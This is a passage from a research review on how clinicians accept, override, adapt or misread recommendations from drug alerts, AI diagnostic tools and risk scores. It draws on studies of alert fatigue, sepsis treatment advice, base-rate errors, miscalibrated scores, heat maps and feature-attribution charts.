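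A hospital may justify using a recommender on the grounds that a doctor checks every recommendation. If the doctor catches two in three errors when the tool is often wrong, but only one in ten when it is rarely wrong, that justification weakens as the tool improves, because each remaining error becomes more likely to reach a patient. Nobody has measured whether the decline is that steep, and doing so would require a large study. Chanda and colleagues collected 92 decisions with wrong advice from 46 physicians. At an error rate of 1%, collecting 92 such decisions would take 9,200 decisions in total, or 575 physicians answering 16 questions each.

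## When do clinicians reject sound recommendations or accept only some of them?

Clinicians also err by dismissing correct recommendations. Much of the evidence comes from drug alerts, because prescribing software records how doctors respond to each one. Doctors reject most of these alerts, and it is difficult to tell which rejections were mistakes.

### Justified and harmful overrides

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about dangerous drug interactions. Overall, clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so an average would mean very little. Only five studies looked at clinical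 outcomes.

An older review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), helps to explain the spread. In most of these studies, pharmacists or physicians reviewed patients' charts and judged the overrides against guidelines. They found that 63% to 100% of allergy overrides, 44% to 89% of dose overrides, and 0% to 95% of interaction overrides were appropriate. Allergy alerts are often easy to dismiss correctly because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction or the allergy record is wrong.

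The range for interaction alerts probably reflects differences between judges as much as differences between prescribers. Two of the studies covered 2009 to 2011, but judges approved of 12% of interaction overrides in one and 68.2% in the other. Judges within a study usually agreed closely, but they had settled on shared criteria first, and another team could settle on stricter ones.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined overrides of drug interaction warnings in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices' system had already screened out many unimportant warnings, but clinicians still overrode 60% of the 24,849 that remained. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. Of the other 158, 34 increased the patient's risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially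 fatal drug reaction, and 26 increased the risk of heart damage. The share of inappropriate overrides may differ among clinicians who override less often.

Overrides judged inappropriate do seem to be more dangerous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* describes an intensive-care study that found 16.5 actual and potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Hindsight may have inflated the difference, since a reviewer who can see from the chart that a patient was harmed may be more likely to judge the override inappropriate. More than 80 of every 100 inappropriate overrides led to no recorded event, so a doctor who overrides a sound alert will usually see nothing bad happen and has little reason to stop.

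### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts caused by their number and low relevance. Pharmaceutical Press cites an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and most of these overrides were justified. Staff who read every alert would have read nearly 14 for each appropriate one, but dismissing them all unread would have meant missing all 28 appropriate alerts.

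Some doctors describe learning to dismiss alerts without reading them in full. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, many of whom recognised an alert from its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest. One compared this to playing whack-a-mole. Many didn't feel fatigued by alerts they could handle this way, and some said that even an alert they closed quickly could prompt a useful thought. Others found it more tiring to work out what an unfamiliar alert required. Some had gone back to reading alerts carefully after making a mistake, but they tended to slip back into the old habit.

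Alert fatigue has two common explanations. Clinicians may receive too many alerts to pick out the ones that matter, or they may become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about care such as vaccinations and screening, and about 1,000 drug alerts.

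Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If a clinician would otherwise accept 20% of reminders, one more per visit would lower that to 14%, and a second to about 10%. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in that share.

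However, clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Both results count against desensitisation and heavy workload as explanations, at least for reminders. The study provides much weaker evidence about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further. It also compared clinicians with one another rather than changing the number of alerts, so an unmeasured difference between practices could explain the results. Desensitisation may also depend on the purpose of the alert, since Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

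A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, though it is often taken as proof. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. They argue that if fatigue alone were the cause, clinicians would override every type of alert at similar rates. In one study they discuss, interaction alerts had more inappropriate overrides than any other type, but not the most overrides overall, which suggests that clinicians were misjudging interactions in particular. If so, reducing the number of alerts might help less than making clear how dangerous an interaction is. Ray and colleagues would measure fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a known starting level, which few hospitals could currently do.

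How forcefully an alert interrupts also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The levels covered different problems, so the force of the alert doesn't explain all of the difference. A doctor whose prescription is stopped may also remain unpersuaded and look for another way to enter it.

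### Workarounds

Many systems prompt doctors for a reason when they override an alert, and the most common answer is "will monitor". This can be a good reason, because some drug combinations are safe as long as someone checks the patient's blood regularly. But a doctor can pick it from the list even if no one intends to do the checks, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that reasons like this give little insight into alert fatigue.

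The junior doctors in Newton's study described entering nearly meaningless reasons for rejecting alerts. One said that nobody had explained how to respond to alerts, "so you just choose something that makes sense". Another recalled often selecting "advice ignored" when more junior, without really understanding why. In some of the studies in the 2020 review, doctors chose "other" and typed nothing. Although the doctors weren't lying, anyone who later reads the log to find out why they reject an alert will be misled.

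Staff may also disable alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients on ordinary wards, included 48 studies that looked at alerts, and the effects were mainly negative in 30 of them. Some staff ignored alarms, and in a few cases they deliberately disabled or avoided them because they knew from experience that nurses couldn't keep up with them. These alarms report a measurement instead of recommending a treatment, but the same reasoning would apply to a sepsis alert.

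Entering false data to obtain or avoid a recommendation would be more serious than giving a false override reason, which mostly misleads whoever audits the alerts. A doctor who can't get past a mandatory stop could split a large dose into two orders, or change the recorded diagnosis to one for which the drug is allowed. The false diagnosis would then stay in the chart, where colleagues and other software would rely on it. There is little published evidence on how often clinicians enter false data, and prescribing records are unlikely to reveal it, because an invented diagnosis looks the same as a real one. Some of the prescriptions counted as stopped by mandatory alerts could have gone through later in another form.

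### Tools that doctors stop opening

Doctors have to respond to an alert, even if only to close it. Other decision-support tools give no advice until someone opens them, so doctors can reject their advice by not asking for it.

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a trial published in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The four-week trial covered 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department, where one unit had the system and a parallel unit worked as usual. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events.

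Use of the system nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a physician would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If a physician had a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, that chance would be about 42% after one hour, 21% after four and 7% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. That is plausible, but the figures are for hours worked, which measure tiredness only indirectly. Late in a shift, a doctor may have more patients waiting or may be finishing with patients whose main decisions are already made. The decline over the four weeks could have a different cause, such as the novelty wearing off. Doctors also had nearly three times the odds of opening the system for radiology consultations, and they would probably have been less selective if fatigue were the only cause.

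The doctors may have lost nothing by leaving the system closed, since an output can be appropriate without telling the doctor anything new. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were about nine minutes shorter with the system, though the difference was not statistically significant. But low use would have diluted any benefit, so the trial can't show what would have happened if doctors had kept opening it.

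### When the model alone does better

The best-known example of doctors failing to benefit from good advice is a trial run in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders scored the reasoning much as in the Qazi trial, without knowing which group an answer came from.

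The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 directly, its median score was 92%.

Many of the physicians probably never saw answers as good as those that earned the model 92% on its own, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that they rejected sound advice. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds and gave the model each case in full along with the questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts without training, and only 8 of the 50 used such models every week, so poor prompts may explain some of the shortfall. The scoring also gave credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do more thoroughly than a doctor with an hour for six cases. The result for the model alone comes from three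 attempts at each of six cases, and its advantage over the physicians working without it could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

Most studies have found that doctors do better with AI than without it. In the review by Strong and colleagues, which includes studies from 2015 to 2025, 76 of the 87 that made this comparison reported positive results. That count doesn't measure the size of the benefit, because the studies ranged from X-rays to treatment planning and had different outcomes. Two trials published since Goh's are closer to it in design, the one by Everett and colleagues and the one with Spanish family doctors. Doctors diagnosed better with AI in both.

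A doctor using an AI tool can do better than a doctor working alone but still do worse than the tool alone. Suppose that a doctor answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a tool answers 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will both be right on 72 questions and both wrong on 2. They will disagree on the other 26, with the tool right on 18 and the doctor right on 8. A doctor who always defers to the tool will get 90 right. One who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin will average 85, which is better than working alone but worse than the tool. To beat the tool, the doctor has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, which requires being good at recognizing when the tool is wrong.

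Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who think doctors generally can't improve the results of an AI that outperforms them. The essay cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results where people outperformed the AI, but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion, since Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations.

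Emanuel and his co-authors blame this partly on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. They say that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find it, and that it is strongest among experts. The clinical evidence is less consistent. The palliative-care clinicians in Bruun's experiment showed the opposite preference, and Goh's trial doesn't show that its physicians distrusted the model. Algorithm aversion also isn't needed to explain the losses, because in the example above, a doctor with no prejudice would lose five correct answers just by being unable to tell good advice from bad.

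### Agreement with a first opinion

Selective acceptance means taking or rejecting advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. The most obvious reason is whether the advice agrees with what the clinician already thought. If the doctor in the example accepted the tool's answer only when it matched their own, they would still get 80 questions right. They would feel more confident, with some justification, because they would be right in 72 of the 74 cases where they and the tool agreed. But the tool would never correct a mistake, and the log would record that the doctor accepted its advice 74% of the time.

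The dermatologists in Küper's experiment rarely changed a wrong first answer, even when the aid was right. This pattern fits confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing belief, but it would also fit ordinary caution about an unfamiliar tool. A doctor who has formed a firm opinion from the evidence should need some persuading to change it. To establish confirmation bias, the experiment would need to show that the dermatologists accepted weak advice when it agreed with them but held equally weak advice to a higher standard when it didn't.

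Clinicians may reject a drug alert because they are following a prescribing decision that someone made months earlier. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that warn prescribers when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before, but only 37 of 949 (4%) for patients who had not.

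Many of the 60% may have been sound decisions. If a patient has taken a painkiller for years without trouble, that is some evidence that it is safe for them, and "patient has tolerated this before" is among the most common reasons for overriding drug alerts. But past tolerance may count for less if the patient is older now or the new course is longer, and renewing a prescription is easier than reconsidering it. The clinicians took some account of the danger, since they overrode 30% of alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism and 39% for those with moderately slow metabolism. Override rates also varied widely by specialty, from 4% in emergency medicine to 52% in family and internal medicine and 57% in rheumatology. Family doctors and rheumatologists probably write more repeat prescriptions for long-term pain, which might explain much of the variation.

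Clinicians could also apply the same advice differently to different groups of patients, for example by taking a warning about a woman's heart less seriously than one about a man's. In the painkiller alert data, which offer only a limited test of this, clinicians overrode 40% of alerts for men and 36% for women, a difference that could easily be chance (P = .10). The data can't show whether override rates differ by race, because all but 59 alerts concerned white patients. Even a clear difference in override rates would not prove bias, because the groups might differ in how long they had taken the drugs or what alternatives they had.

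### One recommendation, several options, or a list of things to avoid

A doctor can do little with a drug alert except accept or reject it. But many treatment decisions have several parts, and a doctor can follow the advice on one part and change another. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors do this and whether it leads to better decisions.

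The AI system recommends how to support the circulation of a patient with sepsis over the next four hours. It finds the 100 most similar cases in a database of intensive-care records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest rate of death in hospital. The twelve possible treatments combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics to remove it) with three about vasopressors (none, one or several).

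The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients it hadn't seen in training. Its recommendations scored better overall than the treatments the patients' doctors had chosen, on a measure that combined survival with changes in the severity of illness. The advantage disappeared for some types of complex patients, such as those with abnormal results across many organ systems. For them the estimates slightly favoured the doctors, though not significantly. Having too few similar cases may be part of the problem, since 100 cases spread across twelve treatments leave only about eight for each.

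For the experiment, the researchers wrote six complex cases about this kind of patient, based on real records. Then 228 American critical care physicians each chose treatments for four to six of them. Each case had 14 to 16 possible plans, including some the system couldn't recommend, such as giving fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the patient didn't respond. Five experienced intensive-care specialists had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing any AI output. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

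The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats. "Recommended Treatment" showed the single plan with the lowest estimated risk of death. "Options to Consider" showed the two or three plans with the lowest risk, and "Options to Avoid" showed the one to three with the highest. The researchers expected the two less directive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by making them think for themselves. Each physician also handled one randomly chosen case with no advice.

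| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

In the main analysis, which counted optimal choices, no format differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest (P = .077), and it led to significantly better decisions than the list of options to avoid (P = .002). Sivaraman and colleagues' preregistered analysis used the full seven-point ratings instead. In that analysis, the difference between those two formats was barely significant (P = .049), and the single recommendation's advantage over no advice was smaller. One supplementary analysis, which counted "good enough" choices and adjusted for the quality of the advice, found a significant benefit over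 no advice. Because the data were analyzed in several ways, this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that physicians didn't simply follow the recommendation, but seeing it could account for only about nine of the 24.5 points. Physicians made optimal choices 47.1% of the time without advice, so they were already about 15 points better than the system on these cases. The remaining nine points might be due to chance.

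### Advice adaptation

Sivaraman and colleagues use the term "advice adaptation" for changing a recommendation into a different plan instead of accepting or ignoring it. To measure this, they placed treatments on a grid with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A plan was "adjacent" to the recommendation if it matched on one axis and was one step away on the other. For example, if the system recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician who gives the fluid and adds one vasopressor has chosen an adjacent plan.

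When the single recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose an adjacent plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for physicians without advice. When it was good, they did so 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% without advice. So they tended to adjust the recommendation when it needed adjusting. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. In the case of a woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure, seeing the recommendation made physicians 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional vasopressor plan, which the system could not recommend.

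The same physicians also over-relied on the system. They chose its exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, although some physicians improved on the poor ones instead of accepting them.

The less directive formats did not protect physicians from bad advice as the researchers had hoped. When the options to consider were poor, physicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% without advice. When the list of options to avoid included a good plan, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Some physicians who saw several options complained that the suggestions contradicted one another, and 23 of those who saw the options to avoid said they would rather be told what to do. Physicians may find a single plan easier to compare with their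 own, which would leave them more attention for the patient.

A physician can have good reasons to accept only part of a recommendation like this. The system's estimate is informative but rough, and the physician has information it lacks, such as physical examination findings. If the system recommends less fluid than the physician had planned, it may be sensible to give somewhat less fluid but keep the vasopressor that the patient's blood pressure seems to require. This differs from selective acceptance because the physician changes the part of the plan that the evidence doesn't support, whether or not that part matches their first idea. The two can look identical to an observer, so distinguishing them requires an independent rating of the result, which the five specialists provided here.

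The reason for the adaptation is less certain. The researchers think that a surprising recommendation led physicians to reconsider the case, but they added this part of the analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result. Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient. One of them felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. If that feeling was what helped, a simple request to think again might have worked as well as the recommendation, but no group in the experiment received such a request.

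Override rates for drug alerts also include some cases in which doctors adapted the advice instead of rejecting it. "Will adjust the dose as recommended" is a common reason for overriding an interaction alert. A doctor who gives that reason and does adjust the dose has acted on the warning and kept a drug the patient needs, but the software records an override.

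## How are recommendations and risk scores misread?

A clinician can consider a recommendation or risk score carefully and still misuse it by misunderstanding what it means. Most of these misunderstandings make it seem more certain, or more relevant to the decision, than it is.

### Flags and diagnoses

Suppose software screens 1,000 hospital patients for sepsis, and 50 of them (5%) have it. The software flags 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of patients without sepsis unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without it. Only 40 of the 135 flagged patients have sepsis, which gives a positive predictive value of about 30%.

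If a flag raises the chance of sepsis in a patient with a fever from 5% to 30%, it usually justifies a closer look. But a doctor who reads it as a diagnosis will be wrong about seven times in ten. In those cases, the patient may get unnecessary antibiotics, and the doctor may stop looking for the real cause of the fever.

The positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

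The table applies the same software to 1,000 patients at four levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Flagged and ill | Flagged but not ill | Share of flagged patients who are ill | Share of unflagged patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |

A sepsis flag could therefore be fairly reliable in intensive care and usually wrong on a general ward, even if the software worked equally well in both. A doctor who moves between the two can't assume a flag means the same thing in each.

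Clinicians tend to be poor at this calculation. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care (*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 2021). One question described a disease affecting one person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 1,000 people, the test would find the one ill person and wrongly flag about 50 others, so a positive result would mean a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95%. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues put a similar question to 414 family physicians in Istanbul and got the same median answer (*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 2024).

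Many respondents probably mistook the specificity for the answer. The technical wording may have confused some, but practitioners also made large errors on familiar cases. Those in the American survey put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, although the evidence supports 3% to 9%.

Much of the error came from practitioners' estimates of the chance of disease before the test. One case described a 65-year-old man who had no pain or difficulty urinating. Morgan and colleagues calculated from each practitioner's estimates that the median practitioner multiplied the odds of infection by nine after a positive urine culture, as the evidence supports. But practitioners had started from a 20% chance of infection, when the true figure was at most 1%. Starting from 1%, the same adjustment gives about 8%. After a positive culture, 71% of practitioners would have prescribed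 antibiotics. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many of these specialists also neglected the starting probability to some degree when they interpreted test results.

These surveys concerned tests, not software alerts. Clinicians override most drug alerts, so they don't treat every flag as proof. They are probably more likely to mistake a flag for proof when the tool is new or its output looks like a laboratory result.

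The absence of a flag is also easy to misread. In the sepsis example, 865 patients get no flag, and ten of them have sepsis. An unflagged patient's risk is therefore about 1.2%, well below the 5% for all patients, which is some reassurance. But those ten are a fifth of all the patients with sepsis. A doctor who finds signs of sepsis in an unflagged patient should usually give the signs more weight than the absence of a flag.

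A missing flag can mean even less after a tool moves to another hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. One of the models flagged 42% of the X-rays that showed edema (fluid in the lungs) at the original hospital, but only one of 121 (0.8%) at Stanford. A Stanford radiologist who took a missing flag to mean no edema would have missed the other 120.

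### Scores that only rank patients

Given one Stanford X-ray with edema and one without, the model would still have scored the one with edema higher about 83% of the time. But nearly all its edema scores fell below the threshold that the researchers had set using data from the first hospital.

A model can rank patients well even when its scores are poor estimates of their actual risk. Scores are calibrated if they match actual rates, so that about 30% of patients who score 30% have the condition. Suppose a model gives three groups of patients scores of 90%, 60% and 30%, when their actual risks are 9%, 6% and 3%. It ranks the groups perfectly but overstates every risk tenfold. A doctor could safely use it to decide whom to see first, but not to decide who needs a risky treatment.

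The mix of patients in the training data can cause this kind of inflation. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart professionals a prototype that gives the percentage risk that a patient's heart failure is about to worsen sharply. They had trained the model on 95 sets of laboratory results from patients whose condition had worsened and 78 from patients whose condition had not. Among patients monitored at home, the share about to deteriorate would be far smaller.

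Suppose 5% of the home patients deteriorate, and the model gives one of them a score of 83%. That score means odds of 83 to 17, or 4.9. The odds in the training data were 95 to 78, or 1.2, so this patient's results raised the odds about fourfold. Multiplying the home patients' starting odds of 5 to 95 by four gives about 0.21, or a probability of 17%. For a score of 67%, the prototype's default threshold for alerting the cardiologist, the same calculation gives 8%. This assumes that the scores were accurate for the training mix and that the two groups differ only in how common deterioration is.

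Haas and colleagues built the model to study explanations and state that it is not fit for clinical use. It is unclear how often clinicians take such percentages literally. One cardiologist in the study said a probability of 83% alone told them little and they would rather know how much it had risen. That is a sensible way to use a poorly calibrated score, because comparing a patient's current and earlier scores depends less on the accuracy of either one.

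### A model's stated confidence

Language models can also rate their own confidence when asked, and a doctor may assume that a confident answer is likely to be right. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested this with photographs people had taken of their own skin. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) each gave up to three ranked diagnoses per case, with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Three dermatologists had reviewed each of the 318 cases and rated their confidence on the same scale.

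The models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5, so nearly every case must have received a 4 or a 5. These ratings had little to do with how difficult the dermatologists found the case, as the correlation between the models' confidence and the dermatologists' was 0.05 to 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

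High confidence didn't guarantee agreement with the dermatologists either. When Gemini rated its confidence in a diagnosis 5 out of 5, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis 67% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 47%.

Across all the ranked diagnoses, those with higher confidence ratings matched the dermatologists' diagnoses more often. This may be mostly because a model gives its second and third guesses lower ratings than its first, which doesn't help a doctor decide which patients need a second look. A clinic that referred only cases with low ratings would refer hardly anyone and would miss many of the cases the dermatologists found hard.

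Agreement with dermatologists is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because dermatologists often disagree with each other. In a harder subset of 78 cases, one dermatologist's first diagnosis appeared on either of the other two dermatologists' lists only 58% of the time. Dolphin and Knowles also left out the companies' strongest models because of cost, and those models' uncertainty ratings may be more accurate. A doctor using one of them would still need evidence that its ratings vary with the difficulty of the case.

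### Heat maps

Image-reading software often produces a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that contributed most to the software's result. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists reported changing their first decision when the software gave a certainty of 70% to 80% and its heat map looked plausible.

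A plausible heat map is weak evidence that the model's result is right. One of the two models that Chapagai and colleagues trained gives each small region of the X-ray a value, and the sum of those values, apart from a constant, is proportional to the score. The usual heat map shows only the positive values. Because the map and the score come from the same values, the map shows where the model's evidence lies but does not independently check it. If the model mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, the map will highlight the shadow, which may make the mistake look more convincing.

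The researchers measured plausibility as the share of the colour that fell inside the chest, divided by the share of the image the chest occupied. A map with colour spread evenly over the image would score 1. This model's maps had median scores between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the flag was right or wrong.

They then tested whether discarding the flags with less plausible maps would lower the share of false flags. At the original hospital, 63.6% of this model's flags were false, compared with 64.8% of the half with the most plausible maps, so the maps didn't help. In Hanoi, the same selection reduced the share from 56.6% to 50.3%. Keeping the flags whose scores were furthest above the threshold worked better, reducing it to 42.1%. That distance is also a measure of confidence, but it comes from the model's calculation, whereas the skin models were prompted to rate their own confidence.

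This measure of plausibility is crude because it would accept a map that highlighted the wrong part of the lung, as long as the colour was inside the chest. A radiologist would notice the error. Such maps are common. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point fell on the abnormality 57.5% of the time for the better of the two models, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark the most representative point. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), an expert graded 116 heat maps from another chest X-ray model, and 31 failed to mark the disease, mostly highlighting hardware such as pacemaker leads instead.

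A heat map marks an area of an image but doesn't show what is wrong with it, so the reader has to supply the explanation. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, a study of lung scans, radiologists agreed on the main description of only 12% of the highlighted areas.

Some small studies suggest that heat maps and other explanations make wrong answers more persuasive. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) had 33 participants, most of them doctors and 15% medical students, judge chest X-rays with AI diagnoses presented in various formats. Half of the AI diagnoses were wrong, and about half of the participants trusted the wrong ones. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, even though participants rated them harder to understand than no explanation. Each format was tested with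 only one wrong AI diagnosis, so the particular X-ray may explain the difference. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiology experts also trusted a wrong prediction more when it came with an explanation, though not a heat map.

Clinicians can also distrust a model because its maps look bad. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that the highlighting was too broad and often in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. They may have been making the same mistake as those who trust a neat map, since both judge the diagnosis by the quality of the map. The results from Chapagai and colleagues suggest that map quality is a poor test of the diagnosis, whether the map looks good or bad.

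### Feature lists and what-if tables

For predictions based on laboratory results and other patient data, the usual explanation is a chart of which inputs raised or lowered the score. A common method, SHAP, takes the difference between the patient's prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. The chart describes how the model reached its number, but it doesn't show what would happen if a doctor changed one of those values in the patient.

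The best predictors are often signs of illness or responses to it rather than causes of it. A model that predicts death may give a lot of weight to oxygen treatment because the sickest patients receive it, but taking the oxygen away wouldn't save them. The review *Artificial Intelligence Drives Advances in Multi-Omics Analysis and Precision Medicine for Sepsis* warns that rankings of predictors mainly reflect statistical associations and that treating them as mechanisms can mislead.

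The heart professionals saw a SHAP chart and a table of "what-if" changes that would alter the predicted risk, such as higher haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Several thought the table could guide treatment, and one cardiologist said it showed which therapies to pursue. Another warned that it might prompt someone to give a transfusion to raise the haemoglobin, which would be the wrong step. A third participant pointed out that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart and one of the model's most important inputs.

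Six of the 15 also misread the table's layout at first. Each of its three rows showed an alternative scenario for the same patient, but they took the rows for measurements at successive times. A doctor who read the table that way might conclude that the patient was already improving.

The wording of an explanation can lead clinicians to read a model's output as causal. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists reviewed statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". In one piece of feedback, the statements were praised as practical guidance for counselling patients. Lowering cholesterol does protect the heart, but doctors know this from trials of treatment. The 15% is only the change in the model's output when someone enters a lower cholesterol value, but the sentence doesn't make this clear, so a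 clinician who took it at face value would not be solely to blame.

Charts of how much each feature contributed to a prediction can mislead even a clinician who doesn't take them to show causes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who looks at how much a patient's age contributed to a prediction. The doctor may assume that age would contribute about the same amount for similar patients, or that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older, but neither is necessarily true.

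The chart also depends on the method that produced it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of a sepsis treatment tool, notes that the tool's combination of model and SHAP gave more clinically sensible charts than the alternatives. If developers choose a method partly because its charts look sensible, a sensible-looking chart is weaker evidence that the model reasons as a doctor would.

The interviews and surveys show how clinicians interpret these explanations, but not how those interpretations affect treatment. No one in the heart study had to decide whether to give a transfusion, and a cardiologist who finds a what-if table persuasive in an interview might reconsider before acting on it.

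### Citations

Some language-model tools search a medical library and cite the passages they used. A cited passage may discuss the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct, and a hurried reader can easily miss this.

Chanda and colleagues designed their dermatology experiment to examine this. Each of the 46 physicians marked whether each passage the model cited supported the model's answer, then decided whether to revise their own first answer. The researchers asked them to judge support separately from whether the answer seemed correct, and hid the titles of the guidelines and textbooks so that a source's reputation couldn't sway them.

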